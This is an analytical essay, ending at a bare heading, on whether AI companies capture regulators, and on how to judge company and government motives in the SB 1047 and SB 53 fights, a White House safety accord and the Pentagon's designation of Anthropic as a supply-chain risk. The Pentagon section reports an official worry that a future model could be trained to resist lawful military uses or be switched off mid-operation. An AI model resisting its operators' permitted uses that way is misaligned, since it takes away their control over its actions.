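Scholars have often accepted weaker evidence of capture. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large firms had stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust once they complied with them. He presumed that they liked the limits because newcomers would have to pay to meet them. Carpenter and Moss object that the firms could also have stopped asking because of inertia, public support for the limits or the difficulty of changing any American policy. Critics who suspect that Anthropic wants compulsory audits because it already pays for its own reason much as Viscusi did.

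Even a frank private letter can prove less than it seems to. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission supervising the railways would increasingly take their view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but it records only a prediction by someone with a stake in the matter. Similarly, an embarrassing email from an AI executive could be excellent evidence of what the company hoped for without showing whether the company got it.

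Whether a sincere company can be guilty of capture depends on the definition. Carpenter and Moss say that firms must "actively and knowingly" push regulation away from the public interest. On a strict reading, this excludes a company that sincerely believes its preferred rule is good for everyone, even if it is wrong. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, ask only whether industry influence produced a policy that goes against the public interest. Under their definition, Anthropic could be guilty of capture even if its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes everything he says about regulation.

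Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Weak capture makes a regulation worse but still leaves the public better off than no regulation would. Strong capture does so much damage that the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or completely replaced. Suppose a safety law could be worth $10 billion to the public, and a lab's influence wastes $2 billion of that. The law would still be worth $8 billion, so the capture would be a reason to amend it rather than reject it. To argue from capture alone that the country is better off without Amodei's law, Sacks would have to show that the capture would be strong.

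The public interest is hard to measure. Carpenter has suggested on ProMarket that one could ask whether special interests have turned policy away from the purpose of the statutes that elected politicians have passed. That would work for a law already in force, such as the EU's AI Act, but it doesn't help much with US federal policy on frontier AI, because Congress hasn't passed a statute to compare the policy with.

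The law professor Cary Coglianese describes another difficulty in identifying capture in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*. Suppose lobbying cuts a rule's cost to industry from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion. The industry is better off than under the original plan but worse off than with no rule, and the original plan may have cost far more than it was worth. Coglianese observes that people on the left see capture in weak laws, while people on the right see it in strict laws that burden small firms and newcomers.

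Companies may win rules that keep competitors out, as Stigler thought they usually did, or they may weaken rules that cost them money, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Carpenter and Moss think the plausible cases of capture in recent decades have mostly been corrosive.

### Interviews with people who watch AI policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, academics and other researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviews were with people at European organisations. They did not contact anyone who worked for a general-purpose AI developer at the time.

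The interviewees were shown a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, or deciding which problems and solutions officials talk about, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners as well as formal lobbying, came up in 13. Ten interviewees named academic capture, in which companies shape research by paying for it or supplying the computing power. Nine named information management, such as withholding what a model was trained on.

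These are counts of interviewees' opinions about what is important. Only four interviewees named donations and gifts, but this doesn't show that agenda-setting changes more laws than money does. The interviews also took place before the fight over SB 1047 and before the AI industry's super PACs existed.

Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, and two of them were doubtful. One said that AI companies weren't yet trying to build regulatory barriers because their products hadn't succeeded commercially. That reason no longer applies, now that Anthropic and OpenAI each earn billions of dollars a quarter. The other said that these barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. This is still a good point about competition among the largest labs, but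 it is less convincing for a smaller developer of open-weight models.

One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, came closer to Sacks's view. The staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. Another interviewee thought that some companies sincerely put public safety first.

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against saying they have. They also question the sincerity of some who allege capture, particularly companies whose accusations serve their own interests. Their examples include LeCun and Andreessen Horowitz.

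The sample is small, and the researchers chose it partly by convenience and referral. They say that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. One of their two sources for this is Perrigo's report on OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, which will be familiar to readers.

### A hundred news articles

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers and "ethics washing". They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They conclude that policymakers and the public should treat capture as an emergency.

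The count of 249 depends heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. They drew 25 at random from a set of 100 that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum, and that set deliberately consisted of articles about regulation and attempts to shape the story around it. Unsurprisingly, they found capture mechanisms in all 25. The other 75 came from Reuters. The researchers searched Google News for articles published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They kept Reuters articles whose titles contained words such as "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" or "regulation", picked out the relevant ones, and sampled from those. (A summary by the researchers' own lab describes all 100 articles as coming from around these events, which makes the collection sound more systematic than it was.)

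Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the forum and 3 per cent of those from Reuters. The "revolving door", in which people move between government and the companies it regulates, appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent. Most lobbying never makes the news, so these figures reflect what researchers share with one another and what Reuters reports much more than how often companies do these things.

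Two people read each article separately. They initially recorded exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. They then discussed every disagreement and settled on a final list. Discussion can correct mistakes, but because the two readers initially agreed so little, another pair might well have produced a different total.

Some of the 27 mechanisms also fall outside what Carpenter and Moss would call capture. After efforts to shape public debate, the most common group was "elusion of law", which includes ignoring or misreading existing laws on copyright, privacy and competition. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking copyright law, but doing so doesn't change the law or make officials stop enforcing it.

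Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their list could help journalists and investigators decide what to look for, but it doesn't support their talk of an emergency, because they count attempts whether or not they succeed.

Their record of the arguments people used is more informative for the dispute about Anthropic. The readers wrote these down in their own words and later sorted them into 11 groups. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape. The rest include appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness, claims that lawmakers don't understand technology, and offers of self-regulation. All 11 are arguments for less regulation, later regulation or none. No group is for companies' warnings that AI is so dangerous that the government must control who builds it,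 even though the articles cover the months around the first global AI summit in late 2023, when such warnings were common.

### What companies send to federal agencies

An American federal agency generally has to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before it decides. Scholars have worried that companies use this process for "information capture", which means submitting so much technical material that they gain control over the decision.

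Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 dockets, the files that agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. The dockets had 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed short comments, near-copies from mass campaigns and unusable files. They used AI models to find the sources each comment cited and checked samples by hand.

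Businesses submitted 709 of these comments, more than any other group, but cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. The table compares comments of the same length. The researchers' model predicts four citations for a business comment of typical length, and the last column applies each ratio to that number.

| Who commented | Citations compared with a business | Expected citations |
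|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 times | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 times | 9.6 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites, and they did not cite themselves unusually often. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, and only ten of these were businesses. Thirteen were civil society groups and nine were universities.

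Tran and colleagues conclude that the evidence gives little support to the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. That seems right as far as citations go, but their method could miss some of what worries people about information capture. The theory is about volume, so comparing comments of equal length leaves out any advantage a company gets by writing more. The researchers also excluded reports and other material attached to comments, where a company might put its technical evidence. A company can also supply data that nobody else has without citing any source.

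Businesses also sometimes comment through trade associations and coalitions, which cited laws and other legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. If a company leaves the legal argument to its trade association, its own thin comment is poor evidence of how well the industry argues its case.

Tran and colleagues describe businesses as "issue advocates", who try to narrow a regulator's choices, and civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen them. Counting the sources that commenters cite can't establish this, because a campaign group may cite 40 papers that all support the policy it wants. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't examine how commenters used each source or whether the comments had any effect.

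Studies of other federal rules disagree about whether businesses have more influence than other commenters. Early researchers found little sign that they do, while Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues later found that businesses had a disproportionate influence on final rules. Tran and colleagues also describe an analysis by Alexander Love of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the times that agencies cited a comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love thinks that agencies often mention comments to protect themselves in court. A company may therefore have had little influence on a rule that cites its comment many times.

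### Safety work and calls for evidence as ways to avoid rules

Several researchers argue that companies use safety to hold off regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, borrow the law professor Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. One example they give of avoidance is a 2018 deal in which Google and Mastercard used encryption to match online advertising with purchases in shops. Both companies got the commercial information they wanted, but Google could say that neither saw the other's personal data, which helped to place the deal outside privacy rules.

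Frontier labs test their models for dangerous abilities and promise to add safeguards if those abilities reach a certain level. Yew and Judge argue that these voluntary promises make the labs look responsible and establish them as the experts, which steers regulators away from compulsory rules. They compare this to backburning, the practice of deliberately burning a strip of land to stop a larger fire. They quote Amodei's 2024 comment on SB 1047 that the immaturity of AI testing was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

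Yew and Judge use companies' own statements to illustrate how safety work could serve to avoid regulation, but they don't test whether it has prevented any law. They also don't claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere. Later events are mixed evidence for their argument. In June 2026, OpenAI asked for more voluntary testing, which fits the argument well, but Anthropic asked for compulsory tests, which does not. Voluntary safety policies also became the basis of a binding law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish the kind of framework that some of them already had. The voluntary policies may have helped bring about regulation, or they may have kept it mild.

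Calls for more evidence can also delay a law. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print recent objections to AI regulation beside a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which.

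The exercise is clever, but the resemblance is weak evidence of anyone's motives. People who sincerely think the evidence is thin use much the same words as people who are stalling, and the sincere ones are sometimes right. Casper and colleagues themselves warn that those who call for evidence-based AI policy are a diverse group.

The complaint about undisclosed interests is stronger. One prominent article calling for evidence-based policy had 17 authors, five of whom had company ties that the article didn't mention. One of the five was Meta's vice-president of AI research. The authors later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but didn't name the affiliations. Readers were entitled to know about these ties, but the ties don't show that the five argued in bad faith or explain why the other 12 agreed.

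Casper and colleagues also give policy advice that suggests a better way to tell caution from stalling. They argue that governments should first pass rules that produce evidence, for instance by making companies more transparent. Someone who opposes strict rules because too little is known should welcome these evidence-producing rules, and if they don't, they probably want delay. Amodei does fairly well on this test, because he argued for transparency first and Anthropic then backed SB 53.

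These researchers are not entirely independent of one another. Casper suggested the word "backburning" to Yew and Judge, and Wei and colleagues thank him for his comments.

### Pressure for weaker rules and pressure for stricter ones

Sacks and other opponents of regulation accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", but most of the research under that name describes companies resisting regulation. The experts feared weak laws, and the arguments in the news articles were all against regulation. Yew and Judge describe ways to prevent or postpone it, as do Casper and colleagues. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* recounts how large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, which it considers a narrow bill. This research applies more directly to Andreessen Horowitz and Meta, which opposed that bill, than to Anthropic.

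The imbalance likely exists partly because most companies want weaker rules. Carpenter and Moss point out that firms can easily unite behind lower costs for everybody, whereas a rule that keeps competitors out helps some firms in an industry and hurts others. AI investors have also spent large sums opposing state laws, which fits this explanation.

But researchers might also have missed pressure for stricter rules. Wei and colleagues finished their interviews in February 2024, and the Reuters articles end in March 2025. Anthropic's support for SB 53 and both labs' calls for a slowdown came later. Many of the researchers also want more regulation, so they may be less suspicious of a company that supports a safety law than of one that opposes it. The lack of studies showing that Anthropic seeks protection from competitors is therefore only modest evidence that it doesn't.

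There are also general reasons to think AI is vulnerable to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from new technology may make regulatory capture more likely. It cites Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) on three conditions that make capture easier: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. AI meets all three, but this shows only that companies have an opportunity for capture. It doesn't show whether they would use it to weaken a law or to tighten one around their competitors.

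### The missing evidence of cause

Nobody has shown how AI laws would have turned out if companies had not lobbied. Coglianese makes the general point that we can observe lobbying but not influence, because influence is the difference between what officials did and what they would have done without the lobbying.

Google's lobbying over the EU's AI Act shows how hard it is to identify capture. Yew and Judge recount that in 2021 Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the Act. The final law largely does so, with exceptions for certain uses such as high-risk systems. But many programmers and academics with no commercial stake also favor open-source software, and legislators might have written the exemption without hearing from Google. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, warns that a match between an industry's wishes and a policy may only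 mean that the industry and the public wanted the same thing.

Comparing many requests would help show how much lobbying changes a bill. Suppose companies ask for 20 changes and get 12. If legislators also make half of the similar changes that no company asked for, they would probably have made about ten of the 20 anyway, so lobbying seems to explain only about two of the 12. Its effect may be smaller, because companies tend to ask for what they expect to get, or larger, if legislators had already dropped other provisions to avoid a fight. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for an AI law. Tran and colleagues report that computer analyses of comments on other federal rules have found, at best, weak links between what commenters asked for and what the final rules contained.

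The veto of SB 1047 may be the best American candidate for corrosive capture. OpenAI and others openly lobbied against the bill, so the intent and the action are on record. But some members of Congress had also urged a veto, and Newsom gave his own reason, that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Without his private papers or a candid account from an adviser, we can't say whether the companies changed his mind.

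The case that Anthropic captured California's policy to make it stricter is even weaker. Sacks would have to show that without Anthropic, the state would have passed a milder law than SB 53 or none. But Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had already written the stricter SB 1047 without Anthropic's prompting, and Anthropic's best-known contribution to SB 53 is an exemption for smaller companies. Comparing successive drafts of the bill with Anthropic's letters about them could show whether any part became stricter at the company's request.

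## Judging a government's motives

Supporters of SB 1047 suspected that Newsom vetoed it to please the companies, not for the reason he gave. Such a suspicion is harder to test for a government than for a company because more people take part in a government's decisions. A law may need the votes of several hundred legislators who support it for different reasons, so no single motive explains it. But governments also leave better records than companies do. Legislators vote in public, and a court can make officials hand over their memos and emails.

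### Votes, constituents and ideology

In *Capture and Ideology in the Economic Theory of Politics* (1984), the economists Joseph Kalt and Mark Zupan tried to infer US senators' motives from their votes on rules for strip mining, which removes the ground above a coal seam and can ruin the land. Strict rules would cost mine owners and coal users money. If senators served only economic interests in their home states, facts such as how much coal a state had should predict their votes.

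In simplified form, their model was

V = a + b × E + c × I + error

where V is how often a senator voted for strict rules, E stands for the economic interests in the senator's state and I is the senator's ideology. They based I on an environmental group's ratings of senators. A rating could reflect the voters' wishes as well as the senator's convictions, so they first predicted each rating from the characteristics of the state. They counted whatever they couldn't predict as the senator's own ideology. If the state suggested a rating of 40 and the senator scored 70, the extra 30 points were ideology. Those extra points helped to explain the votes on coal, and Kalt and Zupan concluded that one predicts senators badly by treating them as purely self-interested.

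Sam Peltzman objected in *Constituent Interest and Congressional Voting* (1984) that senators serve the people who vote for them and fund them, not the average resident. Two senators from one state can therefore vote in opposite ways while both serve their supporters. When he accounted better for who those supporters were, ideology mattered much less. John Jackson and John Kingdon argued in *Ideology, Interest Group Scores, and Legislative Votes* (1992) that the ratings are calculated from votes, so the method partly uses votes to explain votes. The 30 points may therefore reflect conviction, party loyalty and anything about the senator's donors that the researchers failed to measure.

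The best-known vote on AI, the Senate's 99 to 1 rejection of a ban on state AI laws, would be useless for such a study because nearly all senators voted the same way, leaving almost no differences to explain. The House had already passed the ban, but inside a huge budget bill that members supported or opposed for other reasons. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for that bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was in it.

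### How courts look for a pretext

A pretext is an official reason that is not the real reason for a government's action. American judges often avoid asking about the government's motives, but they have to when someone accuses it of discrimination or of punishing speech.

The standard list of evidence comes from *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a case about a Chicago suburb's refusal to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The Supreme Court told judges to consider the history behind a decision, the events just before it, and whether it falls more heavily on one group. They should also consider whether officials departed from normal procedure, whether the decision conflicts with their usual priorities, and what they said or wrote at the time.

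The developer lost because it could not show that race was a motive. But the court also explained how to handle mixed motives. A challenger has to show only that an improper motive was one of the reasons for a decision, and the government can then win by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Judges can therefore ask what would have happened without the improper motive, instead of weighing an official's motives against each other.

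*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned a plan by the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, to ask people on the 2020 census whether they were citizens. Ross said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents showed that he had wanted the question since soon after he took office, and that his staff had looked for a department that would request it. The Supreme Court accepted that a secretary could reasonably add such a question, and that officials may have unstated reasons alongside their stated ones. But it refused, by five votes to four, to accept the decision because the only reason Ross had given appeared to be contrived, though it did not say what his real reason was.

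Most AI policy never gets this scrutiny, since a governor can veto a bill for almost any reason. Anyone can still use the same list of evidence to judge a government's motives.

### When a position changes

A third method is to check whether a government's position changed when the evidence, its donors' views, the polls or a rival country's actions changed. Often several of these change at once. If a government tightens its rules a week after an accident and a month before an election, it could be responding to either.

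Timing is more useful for ruling out a cause than for establishing one. The House passed the ban on state AI laws in May 2025, three months before the super PAC network Leading the Future existed, so the network's money can't have caused that first attempt at pre-emption. However, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who later funded the network, had already backed Trump in 2024.

### The case for light regulation, and the politics of it

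The Trump administration has resisted new AI laws, and there is a respectable case for doing so. ABC News reported that AI has been a major driver of recent American growth. The downsides of regulation are easy to overlook because nobody sees the medicine it delayed or the company that never started. In an economy of about $30 trillion, rules that took a tenth of a percentage point off growth would cost about $30 billion in the first year and more each year after.

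The second argument is that if American labs have to wait for approval and Chinese labs don't, the most powerful systems may end up in the hands of an authoritarian government, and America's caution won't have made the world safer. Amodei himself makes a version of this argument when he explains why Anthropic shouldn't simply stop.

Supporters of light rules also distrust the companies that ask for strict ones. A new regulator would have to learn about AI from the big labs, and rules written now could lock in today's methods and leading companies. Gage lists this among the beliefs of the investors behind Leading the Future. Pre-emption would also spare companies the patchwork of state laws that OpenAI complained about in 2024. House majority leader Steve Scalise gave a similar reason in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), saying state laws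 are "hurting innovation".

These arguments can hold even if AI is dangerous. Someone could think the danger is serious and still expect regulators to do more harm than good, though that argument gets weaker as the danger grows.

The political explanation for light regulation is that it pleases investors who paid for Trump's campaign, keeps share prices up and gives the president economic growth to boast about. Trump has also made deals with technology firms that tie the economy more closely to their success, according to ABC News. On this account, officials talk about China and startups because those reasons sound better than the political ones.

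The administration's chip policy is a fair test of the China argument. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are used for advanced AI, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. A government that cared above all about staying ahead would probably have blocked the sales. Officials replied that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business from Huawei. They may be right, but the decision at least shows that the administration did not always choose restriction because of the race with China.

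Public opinion explains the administration's policy poorly. In September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump backed building data centres rapidly despite local opposition (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Voters then opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. A president following public opinion would have kept quiet about data centres. Belief in the policy, the influence of donors and a wish for economic growth all explain his behaviour better.

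The exit poll gives politicians a reason to act on AI from now on, but it doesn't show which action to take. Someone worried about electricity bills and someone worried about extinction could both have given that answer.

### Pre-emption and the "HOAX"

Republicans in Congress have tried several times to pre-empt state AI laws and have failed each time. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. If supporters of pre-emption object to having fifty different laws, they should be willing to accept one strict federal law instead. If they mainly want fewer rules, they should prefer pre-emption with little or nothing to replace the state laws. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, told CNBC that both parties disapprove of "preempting with nothing", so Republicans who want pre-emption may have to show which option they would choose.

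The donors have already faced a test of this kind in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken the reporting duties and penalties in the RAISE Act, which brought it closer to California's law. According to CNBC, Leading the Future supports the weaker law and cites that support as proof that it doesn't oppose state laws as such. That is fair, but it also suggests that the network objected to the original bill's strictness at least as much as to its being a state bill.

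Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. This accusation about motive deserves the same treatment as one made against Trump. It has some support, because a slowdown in America alone could help China. But Amodei has long argued for keeping advanced chips out of China, which would be odd if he were trying to help it. The accusation fits him much worse than it would fit someone who wanted to slow American labs and sell China the chips.

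ABC News reports that the administration already tests some companies' models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal agency created under Biden. That doesn't prove that Trump privately believes the warnings, because an official who dismisses the risk of extinction may still want to know whether a model can hack into a power station.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary AI safety accord with Trump. It calls for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

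The official purpose was to make AI safe and win public confidence without slowing AI down. Sceptics think Trump wanted something to show voters and the companies wanted to avoid a law. The date doesn't show which view is right, because Amodei had called for a slowdown 17 days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' behaviour on government websites four days earlier, and the election was five weeks away.

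Events after the election are better evidence. On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A gesture meant only for the midterms would have lost its use in November, so the new deadlines count a little against that explanation, but not against the idea that the accord is a substitute for law. Companies can meet the December deadline before anyone has settled the standards, so hiring auditors will reveal very little. It will be more informative to see whether the auditors publish bad news, and what the White House does to a company that ignores its auditors.

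### Officials with investments in AI

The administration's best-known conflict of interest concerns David Sacks. In *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025), the New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held while he was czar, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had given him ethics waivers. A spokeswoman for Sacks denied that he had a conflict. She said that he had followed the rules, that government ethics officials had told him to sell some kinds of AI investment but not others, and that the job had cost him money.

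Both accounts could be accurate. A waiver means that officials judged an existing interest unlikely to affect someone's work. The count of 449 is also less informative than it seems, because almost every software company now has some tie to AI, and many of the stakes may be tiny. To judge Sacks's motives, one would want to know which decisions he took part in, how much each would have changed the value of his shares, and whether he ever backed a policy that lost him money. Leaving that post didn't test his motives, because he is still an investor and his opinions still match his interests.

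### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Courts have examined the US government's motives towards Anthropic in unusual detail. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. Anthropic sued in two courts, which have disagreed about the government's motives for the designation.

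The first court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, set out the history in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, and that autumn it asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

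On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to drop those as well. If he didn't, the department would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

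The department's main argument is that elected officials and their appointees, not a software supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power". The department also argued that it could not trust the product, because Anthropic trains every new version of Claude, nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned, and a company that objects to some lawful uses might train the next version to resist them. Under Secretary Emil Michael added that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

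Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law was written before AI made it possible to watch so many people. It said the episode with the contractor was a misunderstanding. It also gave evidence that it could not see, change or switch off a model once the department was running it, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

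Anthropic's refusal is one of the better costly signals in its history. Amodei refused after Hegseth had threatened the designation, and Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. It may not have expected such broad measures when it refused. The refusal also brought Anthropic support from the kind of people a lab wants to recruit. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting the company from employees of OpenAI and Google.

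### What the judges said about motive

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. She relied on much the same kinds of evidence the Supreme Court listed in 1977. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric in the posts announcing the measures. The regulations required a risk assessment from the department's intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result. Nobody had recorded which milder measures the department had considered.

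The official reason also changed during the case. On 17 March, Michael said Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk from future versions. Government lawyers eventually said real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

Officials didn't behave as though they feared sabotage, either. Hegseth had considered treating Claude as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin cited the census case and concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext. Clay Calvert of the think tank AEI agreed with much of this, and in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*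 (2026) he criticised officials for making flimsy claims about national security.

The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. It pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the department had kept negotiating after the public quarrel began.

The federal appeals court in Washington accepted this explanation by two votes to one on 25 September, in a case about a separate designation under a broader law. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail.

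| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | Appeals court majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a supplier a risk? | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, even with good intentions |
| Why did the government act? | To make an example of a public critic | Because Anthropic refused a term the department thought essential |
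| Did the missing procedure matter? | Yes, it could have changed the decision | No, because Anthropic got a hearing later |
| What happened to the designation? | Lin set it aside | It remains in force |

The legal conclusions are compatible, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The findings about motive are harder to reconcile. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that even if refusing a contract is not speech, Anthropic can win by showing that officials wanted to punish it for what it said.

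The timing of the measures fits punishment for speaking and punishment for refusing equally well. Lin emphasized that they came one day after Amodei's public statement, but Amodei also refused in that statement, and the measures came on the day Hegseth's deadline ran out.

The breadth of the measures is better evidence of motive. A refused contract term explains why the department would stop buying Claude, but not why the agency that oversees housing finance had to stop using it too, or why a firm that makes tank parts could not use it to answer customers' emails. Lin reviewed those wider measures, whereas the appeals court was reviewing only an exclusion from the department's supply chain, so each court may have been right about the measures it was judging.

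A third possibility is that Hegseth cared little about sabotage or speech and wanted to force Anthropic, and any other supplier watching, to accept his terms. This would explain why he threatened to call the company both a danger and a necessity. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's ruling, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. As in the census case, the evidence that the stated reason was not the real one is stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative.

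Trump appointed both judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* notes, and some readers will discount their view for that reason. The same reasoning would apply to Lin, whom Joe Biden appointed. Henderson is harder to classify this way because a Republican, George H. W. Bush, appointed her.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to a narrower threat. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026),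 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to a rehearing because it had overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. For now, only one of the two designations is in force.

### Newsom's veto and his signature

In his September 2024 veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 picked out models by their size and cost even though a small model in a risky setting could be just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. The political explanation is that he didn't want to anger California's technology companies, or the Democrats in Congress who had urged a veto, before a possible run for president.

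A year later he signed SB 53. In between, experts he had appointed published a report recommending more transparency and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 contains both. This fits his claim that he was waiting for better evidence.

But SB 53 also picks out models by size, using the same computing threshold as SB 1047 but replacing the cost of training with a company's revenue. If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 mainly because of how it chose its models, he should have objected to SB 53 too. He could answer that a poorly chosen threshold does less harm when the duties are light. It seems more likely that he disliked SB 1047's heavier duties, for reasons that could have been principled, political or both. Drafts of the veto message would help in judging his motives, especially if they showed whether the argument about size came before or after he decided to veto the bill.

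### Europe's delay

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Its official reason was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. It also wanted to simplify European law to help the economy.

Critics saw a surrender to industry and to Trump, who had threatened tariffs over European digital rules. In July 2025, executives of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

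The standards were already late when the executives wrote their letter. The Commission also proposed to let the rules start sooner if the standards were ready sooner, which makes more sense if it was waiting for them than if it only wanted to please companies. It kept the main duties on makers of general-purpose models. American pressure on behalf of the big labs should have eased those duties first, so European industry looks like the more plausible influence. The Commission's records of its meetings with companies and American officials could show whether it considered a shorter delay that would still have left enough time to finish the standards.

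### Britain's change of name

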